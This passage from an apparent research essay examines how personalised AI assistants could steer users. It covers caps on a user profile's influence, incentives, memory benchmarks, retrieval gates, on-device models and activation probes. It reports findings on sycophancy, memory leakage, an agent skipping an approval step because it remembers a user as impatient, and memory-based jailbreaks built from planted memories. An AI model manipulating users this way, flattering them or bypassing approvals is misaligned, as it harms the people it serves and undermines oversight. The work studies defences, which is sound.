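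A developer who wanted to keep the total over ten conversations at 0.223 would have to cap each one at 0.0223. If the assistant recommended plan A to the relaxed customer half the time, it could then recommend it to the anxious customer at most 51.1% of the time. Memory also makes conversations depend on one another, so adding the caps gives a valid limit on the total only if each conversation stays within its cap whatever happened in the earlier ones.

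Influence also adds up within a single answer. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures a text's influence on a model's response by summing its influence on each token. Even a cap of 0.01 per token permits a total of 3 over 300 tokens, or a factor of about 20. A requirement therefore has to state whether its limit applies per token, per answer or per year of use.

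Software can enforce such a cap while the model writes. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for paraphrasing documents without revealing their private details. For each token, the model calculates probabilities with and without the sensitive text. The software then mixes the two sets, giving the one calculated with the sensitive text as much weight as the cap allows.

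If the sensitive text were a user's profile, the calculation without it would produce the profile-blind answer. Suppose the model would recommend plan A 50% of the time without the profile and 80% of the time with it. Under a cap of 0.223, the mixture can recommend plan A up to 60% of the time, which gives the version with the profile one-third of the weight. Thareja and colleagues measure distance differently, using Rényi divergence, but the principle is the same, and their measure also adds up under repetition.

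The method allows a separate cap for each category of sensitive text, so a developer could set a loose cap for health facts and a tight one for signs of anxiety. But the software has to recognise the sensitive words first, and the mathematics is valid only if one category reveals nothing about another. A note that the customer has worried about bills since her divorce would violate that condition.

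A single cap on the whole profile would harm the deaf customer. Suppose the assistant recommends a plan with many voice minutes to 70% of hearing customers and a data plan to the other 30%. Under a cap of 0.223, it could recommend the data plan to the deaf customer in at most 37.5% of conversations. In at least 62.5%, it would still recommend the voice plan, which she cannot use.

Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the cap depend on how alike two people are for the task at hand. A deaf and a hearing customer might count as very different when choosing a phone plan but identical when choosing a savings account. The researchers were responding to a credit-card company that used data on website visitors' incomes and shopping to decide which cards to show them. They did not want the company to choose the measure of similarity, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation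 to propose it. Whoever sets the measure still has to decide which facts are relevant and express each decision as a number.

### Averages that hide targeting

A cap on the largest ratio is hard to verify, because a tester would have to try every profile, including very rare ones. An average over users is easier to estimate. The usual one is mutual information, which measures how much an answer reveals, on average, about the person who received it. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Researchers developed these measures for privacy, but they also apply to steering, since an answer can reveal something about a profile only if it varies with the profile.

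Mutual information is an average, so like an average effect on persuasion, it can hide severe treatment of a small group. Suppose an assistant always recommends plan A to the 2% of customers who are most anxious about money and plan B to everyone else. An observer who sees the recommendation can tell for certain whether a customer belongs to the anxious group. Yet the mutual information is only 0.14 bits, because for most customers the observer could have guessed correctly without seeing the recommendation.

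An assistant that split its customers in half and recommended plan A to 72% of one half and 28% of the other would also score about 0.14 bits. The same average can therefore result from a moderate difference across all customers or from completely different treatment of a few. A limit on the average also restricts targeting less as the targeted group shrinks. If the assistant singled out one customer in a thousand, the score would fall to about 0.01 bits.

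The largest log ratio exposes this kind of targeting. It is infinite here because the assistant always recommends plan A to anxious customers and never to ordinary ones. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) showed that differential privacy, a standard from database research that caps ratios of this kind, implies a limit on mutual information, but that the converse is false. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) adds that rare disclosures can be of any size even when the average is low.

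*Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols* (2019) argues that averages are a useful supplement to worst-case guarantees because they describe what happens to a typical user. It acknowledges that a system can score well on average despite occasional large leaks. A limit on steering should not focus on protecting the typical user, because the customers most worth targeting may be few. Developers could use an average to monitor a product, but it should not determine whether the product passes.

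### No gain from changing the user

A system has a control incentive if it can earn more reward by changing some variable, such as the user's preferences. The requirement here rules out control incentives over the user's beliefs, preferences or choices. The system may earn reward by serving the preferences she already has, but not by replacing them with ones that are easier or more profitable to serve. Formal versions of the requirement use causal diagrams.

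The requirement affects rewards that look harmless, as well as commissions and sales. If the developer rewards the assistant when customers report being satisfied with their phone plan, the assistant can raise its score either by finding better plans or by persuading customers to expect less from a plan. To meet the requirement, the developer would have to score each recommendation against the needs the customer had when she arrived.

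According to El-Sayed and colleagues, earlier researchers characterised AI manipulation by four aspects: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are the most practical of these for a design requirement, because a developer can inspect what training rewards but has no agreed way to establish whether a model intends anything.

An assistant can still steer people after the reward for sales is removed. An operator can write "promote plan A" in its instructions, and a model trained to follow instructions will probably comply. The assistant could also favour plan A for anxious customers because of a pattern in its training text.

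The table compares the requirements on three versions of the phone-plan assistant. It assumes that the invariance requirement covers anxiety, divorce and deference to experts but exempts deafness, and that the cap of 0.223 applies to the whole profile in each conversation.

| What the assistant does | Invariance | Cap of 0.223 | No control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every customer the same pitch for plan A, after training that rewarded sales of plan A | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
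| Recommends plan A to 60% of anxious customers and 50% of relaxed ones, with no reward for sales | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recommends a data plan to 95% of deaf customers and 30% of hearing ones, with no reward for sales | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The first assistant is not steering anyone in the strict sense, because it does not use profiles. But generic pitches account for most of the persuasion that experiments have measured, and only the incentive requirement addresses them. The cap forbids the wrong thing, because the third assistant treats people differently for an excellent reason, while the second does so for no good reason.

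These results suggest combining invariance for irrelevant facts with a ban on rewarding the system for changing the user. The cap is then most useful for defining how close ≈ has to be. If it applies only to facts that should not matter, it allows the small differences any real system will show without restricting the advice a deaf customer needs.

### Form and substance

A popular rule would avoid much of this difficulty by letting a system personalise the form of an answer but not its substance. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) holds that a system can often safely use a person's preferences about tone, length, formatting and terminology. It calls for stronger controls, including consent and the ability to delete data, for signs of vulnerability and for inferences about health, politics or religion. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*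 (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that users could freely choose reading complexity and style, because these settings make a system more usable and pose few risks to others.

Steering harms the user herself, and tone is one way to steer, so it is only weak reassurance that the risks to other people are few. Matz and colleagues found in their experiments that messages matched to a recipient's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The phone-plan assistant could say that plan A costs the same every month, or that one bad month on plan B could leave the customer with a bill she cannot pay. If the assistant chooses the frightening version because she is anxious, it is steering her, even though it has changed only the form of the message.

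Demir and colleagues include tone in H because of a related worry about stereotypes. They penalise answers that offer women more reassurance or men more technical detail, even for questions where the person's gender is relevant to the content.

"Form" covers features with very different effects. Bullet points or larger type will rarely change which plan a customer picks, but the order of the options, the emphasis on each and the emotional tone can. Even length affects substance, because a short answer leaves facts out. The rule is safe only if every feature that can shift a choice counts as substance. A developer could find out which features shift choices by showing different versions to people with the same needs and comparing what they choose.

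It also matters who chose the form of a response. If a customer asks for brief, blunt answers, that style is part of her request. But an assistant that reassures her because it has learned that she gives in when reassured is not following any request. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that profiling is more likely when a system infers a user's traits than when she states them.

A strict ban on adapting the form of answers would fail some people with reading difficulties. Suppose a man with dyslexia asks the assistant to explain a phone contract. Short sentences and common words would help him. Demir and colleagues want everyone to get the same depth, tone and assumed capability on questions where a personal attribute should not matter. Their rule would prevent condescension towards people who merely write like someone with a reading difficulty, but if applied to dyslexia, it would also deny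 this man an explanation he can read.

A better rule would let the assistant change sentence length, vocabulary and layout while keeping the facts and the recommendation in H. The simpler version would still have to mention the cancellation fee, the higher price after the first year and any cheaper alternative. A numerical cap would have to apply to this content rather than the wording, since almost every simplified sentence uses different words. The incentive requirement would allow the simplification but forbid training that rewarded the assistant for sales made by leaving out the fee.

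### Other hard cases

An allergy is the clearest case in which using a personal fact is warranted. If a user with a peanut allergy asks for a dinner recipe, invariance to the allergy would be dangerous, so the developer has to exempt it. A cap on the whole profile would be little better. If the assistant suggests peanut dishes to 20% of users, a cap of 0.223 would require it to suggest them to the allergic user at least 16% of the time. The incentive requirement would allow the assistant to consider the allergy but would not require it to.

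El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of how missing information can cause harm. Sound reasons may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. But the allergy is irrelevant to a question about mortgages, so a developer cannot draw up one list of relevant facts for all requests, and the system has to judge relevance each time.

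The same fact about a person can serve opposite purposes. Suppose a recovering gambler asks for ideas for a weekend away, and his profile records his recovery. The assistant could use that fact to leave out casinos, or to recommend a casino hotel because he is likely to bet. Invariance to the recovery forbids both uses, an exemption permits both, and a cap limits both equally. The incentive requirement distinguishes them if the assistant would earn something from his bets. But it would not stop the assistant from suggesting a casino just because old conversations show that he used to enjoy them.

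A developer could limit the exemption so that the assistant may use his recovery to make fewer gambling suggestions but never more. Even then, the assistant would be deciding what he should see without telling him, and he might need a room at a casino hotel for a friend's wedding. Zhou and colleagues would require stronger consent and transparency for such a sign of vulnerability. But if he has asked the assistant not to suggest gambling, leaving out casinos is part of what he requested. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people often seek this kind of influence, for instance from coaches and weight-management services.

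For political questions, what a limit should forbid depends heavily on what the user asked. Suppose a woman whose profile suggests that she is conservative asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Under invariance, she would get the same arguments and evidence as anyone else. If she asks which party's programme is closest to her views, the answer has to depend on those views. A cap would allow a slight slant in each conversation, and the slants could add up over an election campaign.

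The incentive requirement's ban on rewards for changing beliefs would not prevent this form of sycophancy. An assistant trained on users' ratings may receive higher reward for matching the woman's opinion, which doesn't require changing it. A developer could extend the ban to rewards for changing her satisfaction with the answer, but this would rule out most training on users' ratings.

Kirk and colleagues treat the limits of personalisation as a question of values and divide the decision among three levels. The law forbids some content, developers set policies within the law, and users choose from what remains. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only more centrist ones. Under this scheme, the woman could ask for a conservative case against a higher minimum wage if the developer allows it. If the assistant instead gave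 her that case because it had inferred her politics, she might mistake it for a neutral answer.

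## Restricting what the system knows about the user

An assistant cannot use a fact that never enters its input. Suppose the phone customer told her assistant in March that bills had frightened her since her divorce, and software saved a summary of this. When she asks about phone plans in October, the software may add that summary to the model's input.

The developer can limit the system's access to the fact at several points. The software could avoid storing it, delete it after a time, or keep it in a store that isn't used for shopping questions. When the customer asks the phone question, the software could withhold the fact or remove details from it before using it. The developer could also keep the whole file on the customer's device, so that the company's servers never receive it.

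### How models misuse the memories they receive

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from a different area of life and had no bearing on the question. In another 200, the question called for a neutral answer, but the memories recorded the user's beliefs or sense of identity. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of the first group, and the median model deferred to the user in 97.8% of the second. Rates in the first group ranged from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

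These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because an automated search had selected the combinations of memories and questions that most reliably caused failures. Each model also answered three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. In a more informative control test, the researchers swapped in memories from other test cases. Failures in the first group fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the particular memories caused most of them.

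*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 questions built around 20 users, scoring the answers for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Every memory system lowered a model's overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without memory. Systems that built elaborate summaries of the user tended to do worse than one that only looked up old text.

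Part of the problem was that the memory systems' search returned entries even for questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention per word as they gave the question.

*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle sensitive memories. It contains 2,400 everyday requests that a model could answer without any history, each paired with a history containing one marked sensitive disclosure. In one case, a user wants a quiet Saturday that will help them feel like themselves again, and their history mentions painting, cycling and a gender transition. A good answer suggests sketching and a bike ride, while a bad one treats "feel like themselves again" as a cue to bring up the transition.

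The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 for unrequested use of the user's history. Without memory, all four models averaged 0.3 or less. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the memory system, and the other three scored between 51.3 and 83.0. The scoring policy is deliberately conservative, and the researchers count some reminders as faults even though some users would welcome them.

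*CIMemories*, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, covers a related failure, in which a model reveals a remembered fact where it does not belong. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the benchmark tests whether models disclose or withhold 147 personal attributes. It applies contextual integrity, the principle that information should travel only in ways that suit the setting where it was shared. Violation rates reached 69%.

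### Storing less

Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers to prevent inappropriate memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately. But a rule against storing a fact has to be applied before anyone knows what the user will ask. A cautious rule would discard the customer's deafness as sensitive health information, though no other fact about her matters more when the assistant helps her choose a phone plan. The software may also fail to follow such a rule, as ChatGPT apparently did with some of the sensitive entries that Dash and colleagues found.

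The wording of a memory can do harm even when the fact is worth keeping. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well* with a benchmark called MIST, which uses 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality that have agreed answers. For each question, one language model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played an assistant, and the two talked for up to four turns each. The model under test then answered the original question, given either the raw conversation or the memories that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

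On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the raw conversation, compared with 41.2% with memories from Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory.

Mem0 returned an average of only 1.3 memories for each moral conversation. These memories kept the user's belief but left out most of the assistant's objections to it. As a result, the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction, because the retraction was the user's own statement and Mem0 recorded it.

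Sycophancy also depends on how software introduces the text to the model. On the moral questions, it was 12.6% when the model read the full conversation with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memories. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real students' histories, where condensed profiles made models more agreeable than full transcripts did.

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They added a prompt warning that memories may record opinions or misconceptions, had the system extract memories from the assistant's turns as well as the user's, and replaced the extracted memories with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation. The table also shows the effect on LoCoMo-MC10, a multiple-choice test of how well a system recalls long conversations.

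| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's turns included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Including the assistant's turns and writing summaries both reduced sycophancy without harming recall, but neither method is ready for a product. When the assistant's turns were included, the system often recorded the misconception and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. The summaries could not reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as a history grows. They suggest that a system should record both positions and who held each. If the phone customer once believed that unlimited calls are always the best value, the system's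 memory of her should also record that the assistant disagreed and why.

A memory could also have an expiry date. Xu and colleagues propose this, along with fields for a memory's sensitivity and source, but did not test it. An expiry date would suit "recently divorced", which stops being true, but not a user's deafness. It would also have to apply to the conversation the memory came from, because a system that rereads old chats could create the same memory again.

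Users can impose some limits themselves. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot let users turn off memory or personalisation and delete what the assistant had remembered. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offered temporary or incognito chats that added nothing to memory. Blocking a whole subject is less common, although Anthropic says Claude leaves sensitive subjects such as health out of its memory by default.

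These settings give someone in the phone customer's position only coarse control. Turning memory off stops the system from using what it has stored about her deafness as well as her anxiety. To delete only the entry about anxiety, she has to find it, and ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers may omit it. She would also have to guess which saved memories might influence the answer to a question about phone plans.

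### Separate stores for separate areas of life

A developer could store information about a user's health, work, money and relationships separately, and let the system open only the stores a request needs. Claude's project memories similarly separate information by project, and the user decides what belongs in each project.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues tested a much weaker form of separation in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (August 2026). A language model sorted each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and housing. The prompt still included all the memories, so the experiment measured only the effect of layout.

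Across seven models on the PersistBench questions, sorting the memories under eleven fixed headings reduced cross-domain leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add its own headings reduced it by 8.8 points, from a starting rate of 56.2%, and leakage fell in every model. This version also made models slightly better at using helpful memories. Dividing each heading into subheadings reduced leakage by 4.2 points.

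Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 96.5% to about 95%. Headings probably could not reduce it much, because a user's opinion about money is filed under the heading that a question about money makes relevant.

Keeping memories in separate stores should prevent more leakage than sorting them under headings, since the model cannot read a store that the software keeps closed. But the software would have to pick the right stores every time, and some memories belong in several. Hannoon and colleagues found that their method tended to fail on memories that were ambiguous or spanned several areas. For example, the customer's fear of bills since her divorce concerns both money and a relationship. If a phone question opened the money store, the model would also see the divorce.

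### Gating memories for each request

A retrieval gate decides which stored memories may enter the model's input for a given request. The simplest kind admits only memories whose similarity to the request is above a threshold. To measure similarity, software converts the request and each memory into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher when the embeddings point in more similar directions.

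Pulipaka and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.6. Average cross-domain failures fell from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the higher threshold blocked almost all memories. When a language model chose the memories instead, cross-domain failures fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy stayed nearly the same.

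A memory's similarity to a question is a poor guide to its relevance. If a customer asks about phone plans, a memory that phone bills frighten her closely resembles the question, but a memory that she is deaf may not. A strict similarity threshold could therefore exclude her deafness, which would help the assistant advise her, while admitting her fear, which it could use to pressure her.

Hu and colleagues also tested five ways of filtering or compressing memories after retrieval. The methods that improved OP-Bench scores most (by up to 20%) often lowered scores on a recall test (by up to 8.5%). The methods that preserved recall improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

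In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained MemGate, a small neural network between the memory store and the language model, to assess whether a memory suits the request.

An ordinary similarity search first finds a set of candidate memories. The software represents the request as a list of 384 numbers, q, and each candidate as another list of the same length, v. MemGate reads both lists, along with the products of their matching entries, and produces a mask, g, made up of 384 numbers between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each entry in v by the matching entry in g. A mask value near 0 almost erases an entry, and a value near 1 leaves it alone. Each memory then receives a new score:

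score = cos(q, v ⊙ g)

Here cos is cosine similarity and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The software ranks the candidates by this score and adds the text of the top few to the prompt. Because the mask depends on the request, the same memory can rank high for one question and low for another.

The gate is trained on 1,640 examples generated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a request, a memory that should inform the answer and a memory that should not. Training raises the suitable memory's chance of selection relative to the unsuitable one's, using plain similarity search as the baseline. It also penalises masks that erase parts of the suitable memory, so the gate cannot succeed by suppressing everything. The language model and the embeddings do not change. Because the examples determine which facts count as relevant, a developer who uses MemGate relies on how GPT-4o-mini separated suitable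 memories from unsuitable ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemGate in several memory systems, including OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can take actions as well as chat. The table gives failure rates for OpenClaw running on GPT-4o-mini. In tool-call drift, a remembered trait changes the settings of an action. For example, an agent that remembers a user is impatient might skip an approval step. In a memory-based jailbreak, a user plants innocent-looking memories that make a later harmful request seem legitimate.

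| Failure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | Not applicable | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Sycophancy | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Tool-call drift | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Memory-based jailbreak | 2.5% | 16.8% | 4.4% |

The gate did not make memory less useful overall. On LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, the score rose from 38.9 to 40.8, although it fell for one category of question. Failures to use a helpful memory dropped from 14.3% to 6.7%, perhaps because fewer distracting memories reached the model. The typical memory search took 1.59 seconds with the gate, up from 1.47.

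MemGate removed most of the leakage but only 2 of the 8.5 percentage points that memory had added to sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues partly blame the model's tendency to agree, but that tendency already accounts for the 25% sycophancy rate without memory. Some memories of the user's opinions probably still get through MemGate because they concern the subject of the question. The results depend heavily on one model, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, produced the answers in the table and judged all of them except the jailbreaks.

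### The gate and the phone plan

Suppose the system has stored four memories about the customer: she is deaf and makes video calls in sign language, she divorced in the spring, she is anxious about money, and she tends to follow expert advice. She asks which of two phone plans to buy. A well-trained gate would rank her deafness first. If the software adds only one memory to the prompt, the model receives the fact it needs without the other three.

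If the software always adds three memories, it also includes two of the others. MemGate's published formula ranks memories but doesn't require a minimum score, so a developer who wants the gate to reject a memory outright would have to add that minimum.

How the software writes memories also limits what the gate can filter. MemGate masks the numbers used for ranking, but the full text of any memory it selects enters the prompt. If a single memory records that she is deaf and has worried about bills since her divorce, the gate must admit all of it or none. Storing one fact per memory avoids this. The store should also keep her budget separate from her anxiety about money, because the choice of plan depends on her budget, not her anxiety.

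Blocking one memory may not hide the fact it contains. In HUSH-Bench, the retrieval systems left out the marked disclosure in about 70% to 77% of cases, and the models brought up sensitive history almost as much without it as with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Mem0 scored 75.2 when the disclosure was present and 71.0 when it was missing. Xu and colleagues explain that other sensitive entries or summaries could remain in the input. In the phone customer's case, a gate that blocked the word "divorced" might still let through notes about a mediator, a new flat and a change of surname.

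In that study, a one-sentence instruction to hold back did better than retrieval and reduced all four models' scores to 0.3 or less. But a prompt instruction works only if the model follows it. The scores also count only visible uses of the history, and Xu and colleagues say that hidden influence needs a separate test. The phone assistant could follow the instruction by never mentioning the customer's anxiety and still open with a warning about surprise bills. A gate that keeps the anxiety out of the input prevents this, at least when the influence would come from stored memory.

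### Removing identifying details

Software can also edit a memory before it enters the prompt. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, use a pattern-matching filter to replace details such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and dates of birth with a placeholder before text reaches the company's server.

Filtering names and numbers out of prompts protects a user's identity much better than it protects her from influence. A prompt that describes a deaf, recently divorced woman who fears bills and trusts experts contains no name or number, but it includes enough for an assistant to tailor a sales pitch to her. A filter that searches for card numbers would also miss the psychological information that Dash and colleagues found in about half of ChatGPT's memories.

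A more useful edit would replace a personal fact with the requirement that follows from it. The phone assistant could receive "needs a large data allowance and few voice minutes" without the reason. The model might still infer the reason, but from less information. The software must first identify which requirement matters for the request, so this edit needs the same judgement of relevance as the gate.

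Some developers instead disguise the whole profile by paraphrasing it or turning it into numbers. Salemi and Zamani object that attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original. They add that if a disguised profile is still informative enough to personalise answers, the company that holds it can run its own queries on it and learn about the user without her involvement.

### Keeping the profile on the user's device

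Salemi and Zamani's alternative, P³, never sends the profile to the server. A large model on the server drafts the answer from the question alone. A small model on the user's device uses the question and the relevant parts of the profile to correct the draft as it arrives.

The server sends ten tokens at a time. The local model keeps each token that it rates at least 5% as likely as its own first choice. When a token falls below that threshold, the local model substitutes its first choice, discards the rest of the batch and returns the text to the server, which continues from there. For example, if the server begins to recommend a plan "with unlimited calls" to a deaf customer, the local model, which has the customer's profile, might replace "calls" with "data". The server would then write the rest of the sentence about data.

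Salemi and Zamani tested the design on personal questions for which each user's requirements were known, and had another model score how well the answers met them. With Qwen 2.5 models, the server model scored 0.424 out of 1 on its own, without the profile. The small model scored 0.395 with the profile. Together they reached 0.462, compared with 0.492 when the server model received the profile directly.

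Salemi and Zamani report that P³ achieves 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality of full disclosure. These figures overstate how much P³ contributes, because the server model already achieved about 86% without any profile. With the Qwen models, P³ recovered 56% of the improvement that the profile made possible, and with Google's Gemma 3 models it recovered 43%.

To measure what the server could learn about the user, the researchers had GPT-4.2 play an attacker who saw the question and the finished answer. The attacker correctly picked the user's profile from five similar ones 24% of the time with P³ and 22.5% of the time when the user had submitted only a question. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The attacker also chose the correct attribute, such as occupation, religion or location, from five options 58.5% of the time with P³ and 55% without it. Each test used 200 examples, so the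 differences amount to three and seven cases.

Most people could not use this design with their current assistants. According to Salemi and Zamani, the interfaces to proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini do not let outside software pause an answer and resume it from an edited point. The experiments ran on data-centre hardware, so they do not show how fast the local model would be on a phone.

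P³ restricts what personal information the company's server receives, but not how the local model uses the profile in its answer. The local model can still adapt a sales pitch to the personal facts it retrieves. If the server drafts a generic case for the commissioned plan, for example, the local model may strengthen the warning about surprise bills because the profile shows that the customer is anxious. The device therefore needs its own retrieval gate.

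### What the request reveals

All these methods share a limit, because a question can itself reveal a good deal about the person asking it. In the attribute test, when the user withheld her profile entirely, the attacker still chose the right attribute about 55% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That figure comes from multiple-choice tests on one set of questions, and an open-ended guess would be harder.

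A model can therefore still receive personal information about the user when its stored memories are withheld. If the phone customer mentions in her message that she has had to watch every bill since her divorce, the model receives that detail even with a perfect gate on stored memories. MemGate deliberately leaves the request unchanged because it uses the request to determine what the user wants.

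Software could also edit her message, but that might delete part of the question. Her remark about watching every bill reveals her anxiety, but the assistant also learns from it that price matters to her. Even if she left all of this out, the model could still infer from her wording that she is worried about money, and a filter on stored memories would not prevent that.

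## Reading and changing the model's internal picture of the user

A model stores its inferences about a user in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes from her message and updates at each layer. When the phone customer writes that she has to watch every bill, the activations may encode that she is worried about money. Researchers can find parts of this inferred profile and change them before the model answers.

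In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that models can form assumptions about who a user is from very little information. They gave three models conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and personality traits. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup, Google's Gemma 2 9B encoded the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero.

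The models seldom disclosed these guesses, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to "What is my race?" But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Even when users said they were white, if they then discussed topics associated with another group, Gemma's activations matched that group more often than the stated one.

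### How a probe reads an attribute

To detect such guesses, researchers use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probabilities to, say, users with low incomes and low probabilities to everyone else. The weights define a direction, and the further a user's activations lie along it, the higher the probability.

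A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### The dashboard study

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read and changed a model's internal picture of the user, and gave users the controls. They worked with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, and four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

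Training the probes required conversations labelled with these attributes. No suitable collection existed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an invented user of a specified kind. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the text. It matched the assigned label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but could not reliably judge education.

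To train the reading probes, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. The best probes identified the right category in 94% to 98% of conversations held back from training. The researchers also trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer an ordinary request. These were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%.

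The researchers then changed the model's picture of the user with a simple sum:

x̂ = x + Nv

Here v is the direction a probe has learned, such as the one towards high socioeconomic status, and N sets the strength of the change. The researchers used N = 8 in ten of the model's layers and repeated the change for every token of the answer.

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers it might affect, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with its internal picture of the user pushed towards a different value each time, such as adolescent and then older adult. GPT-4 then tried to match the answers to the users. It was right on 28 to 30 of the 30 questions with the control probes and on 24 to 28 with the reading probes, while guessing would give about 15. The direction that reads an attribute best is therefore not necessarily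 the best one for changing it.

One of the effects would count as steering if a company profited from it. The chatbot's first answer about transport to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the model's internal picture of the user's socioeconomic status to low, the answer stated that no direct flights were available.

Nineteen people then used the chatbot with a panel that displayed its guesses about them. They could also set any attribute to a value they chose and regenerate the answer. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the probes' accuracy on invented users. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

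Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his status to low. A woman found that she got better answers when she told the system she was a man. The man who had asked about the Maldives also kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had mistaken him for a woman, as the panel showed.

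### Extracting what the model believes

Probes trained on invented or stereotyped users may miss how a model represents real ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided labelling users by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the person in a conversation and treating its answers as its beliefs, whether or not they were true.

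Five of their 13 attributes are demographic, such as income and political orientation. The other eight describe the user's attitude or state of mind, including perceived emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. The phone assistant could exploit several of these.

The method uses two frozen copies of a model. The first processes a conversation, and a small trained component, A, compresses its activations at one layer from 4,096 numbers to 128, called the user vector. The second copy receives only a question about the user, without the conversation, and a second trained component, B, adds the user vector to its activations. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the model gave with the whole conversation. The user vector has to contain the information required for those answers, because the second copy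 has no other source for it.

Holmov and colleagues trained A and B on about 50,000 texts, a mixture of real conversations and adversarial prompts. They then tested whether probes could read the model's picture of the user from the user vector, and whether editing the vector changed that picture. The reading scores in the table are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. Random vectors scored about 0.32. The other columns show how often an edit changed the model's multiple-choice answers about the user.

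| Model | Reading: user vector | Reading: full activations | Changed by editing the user vector | Changed by editing full activations | Changed by a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

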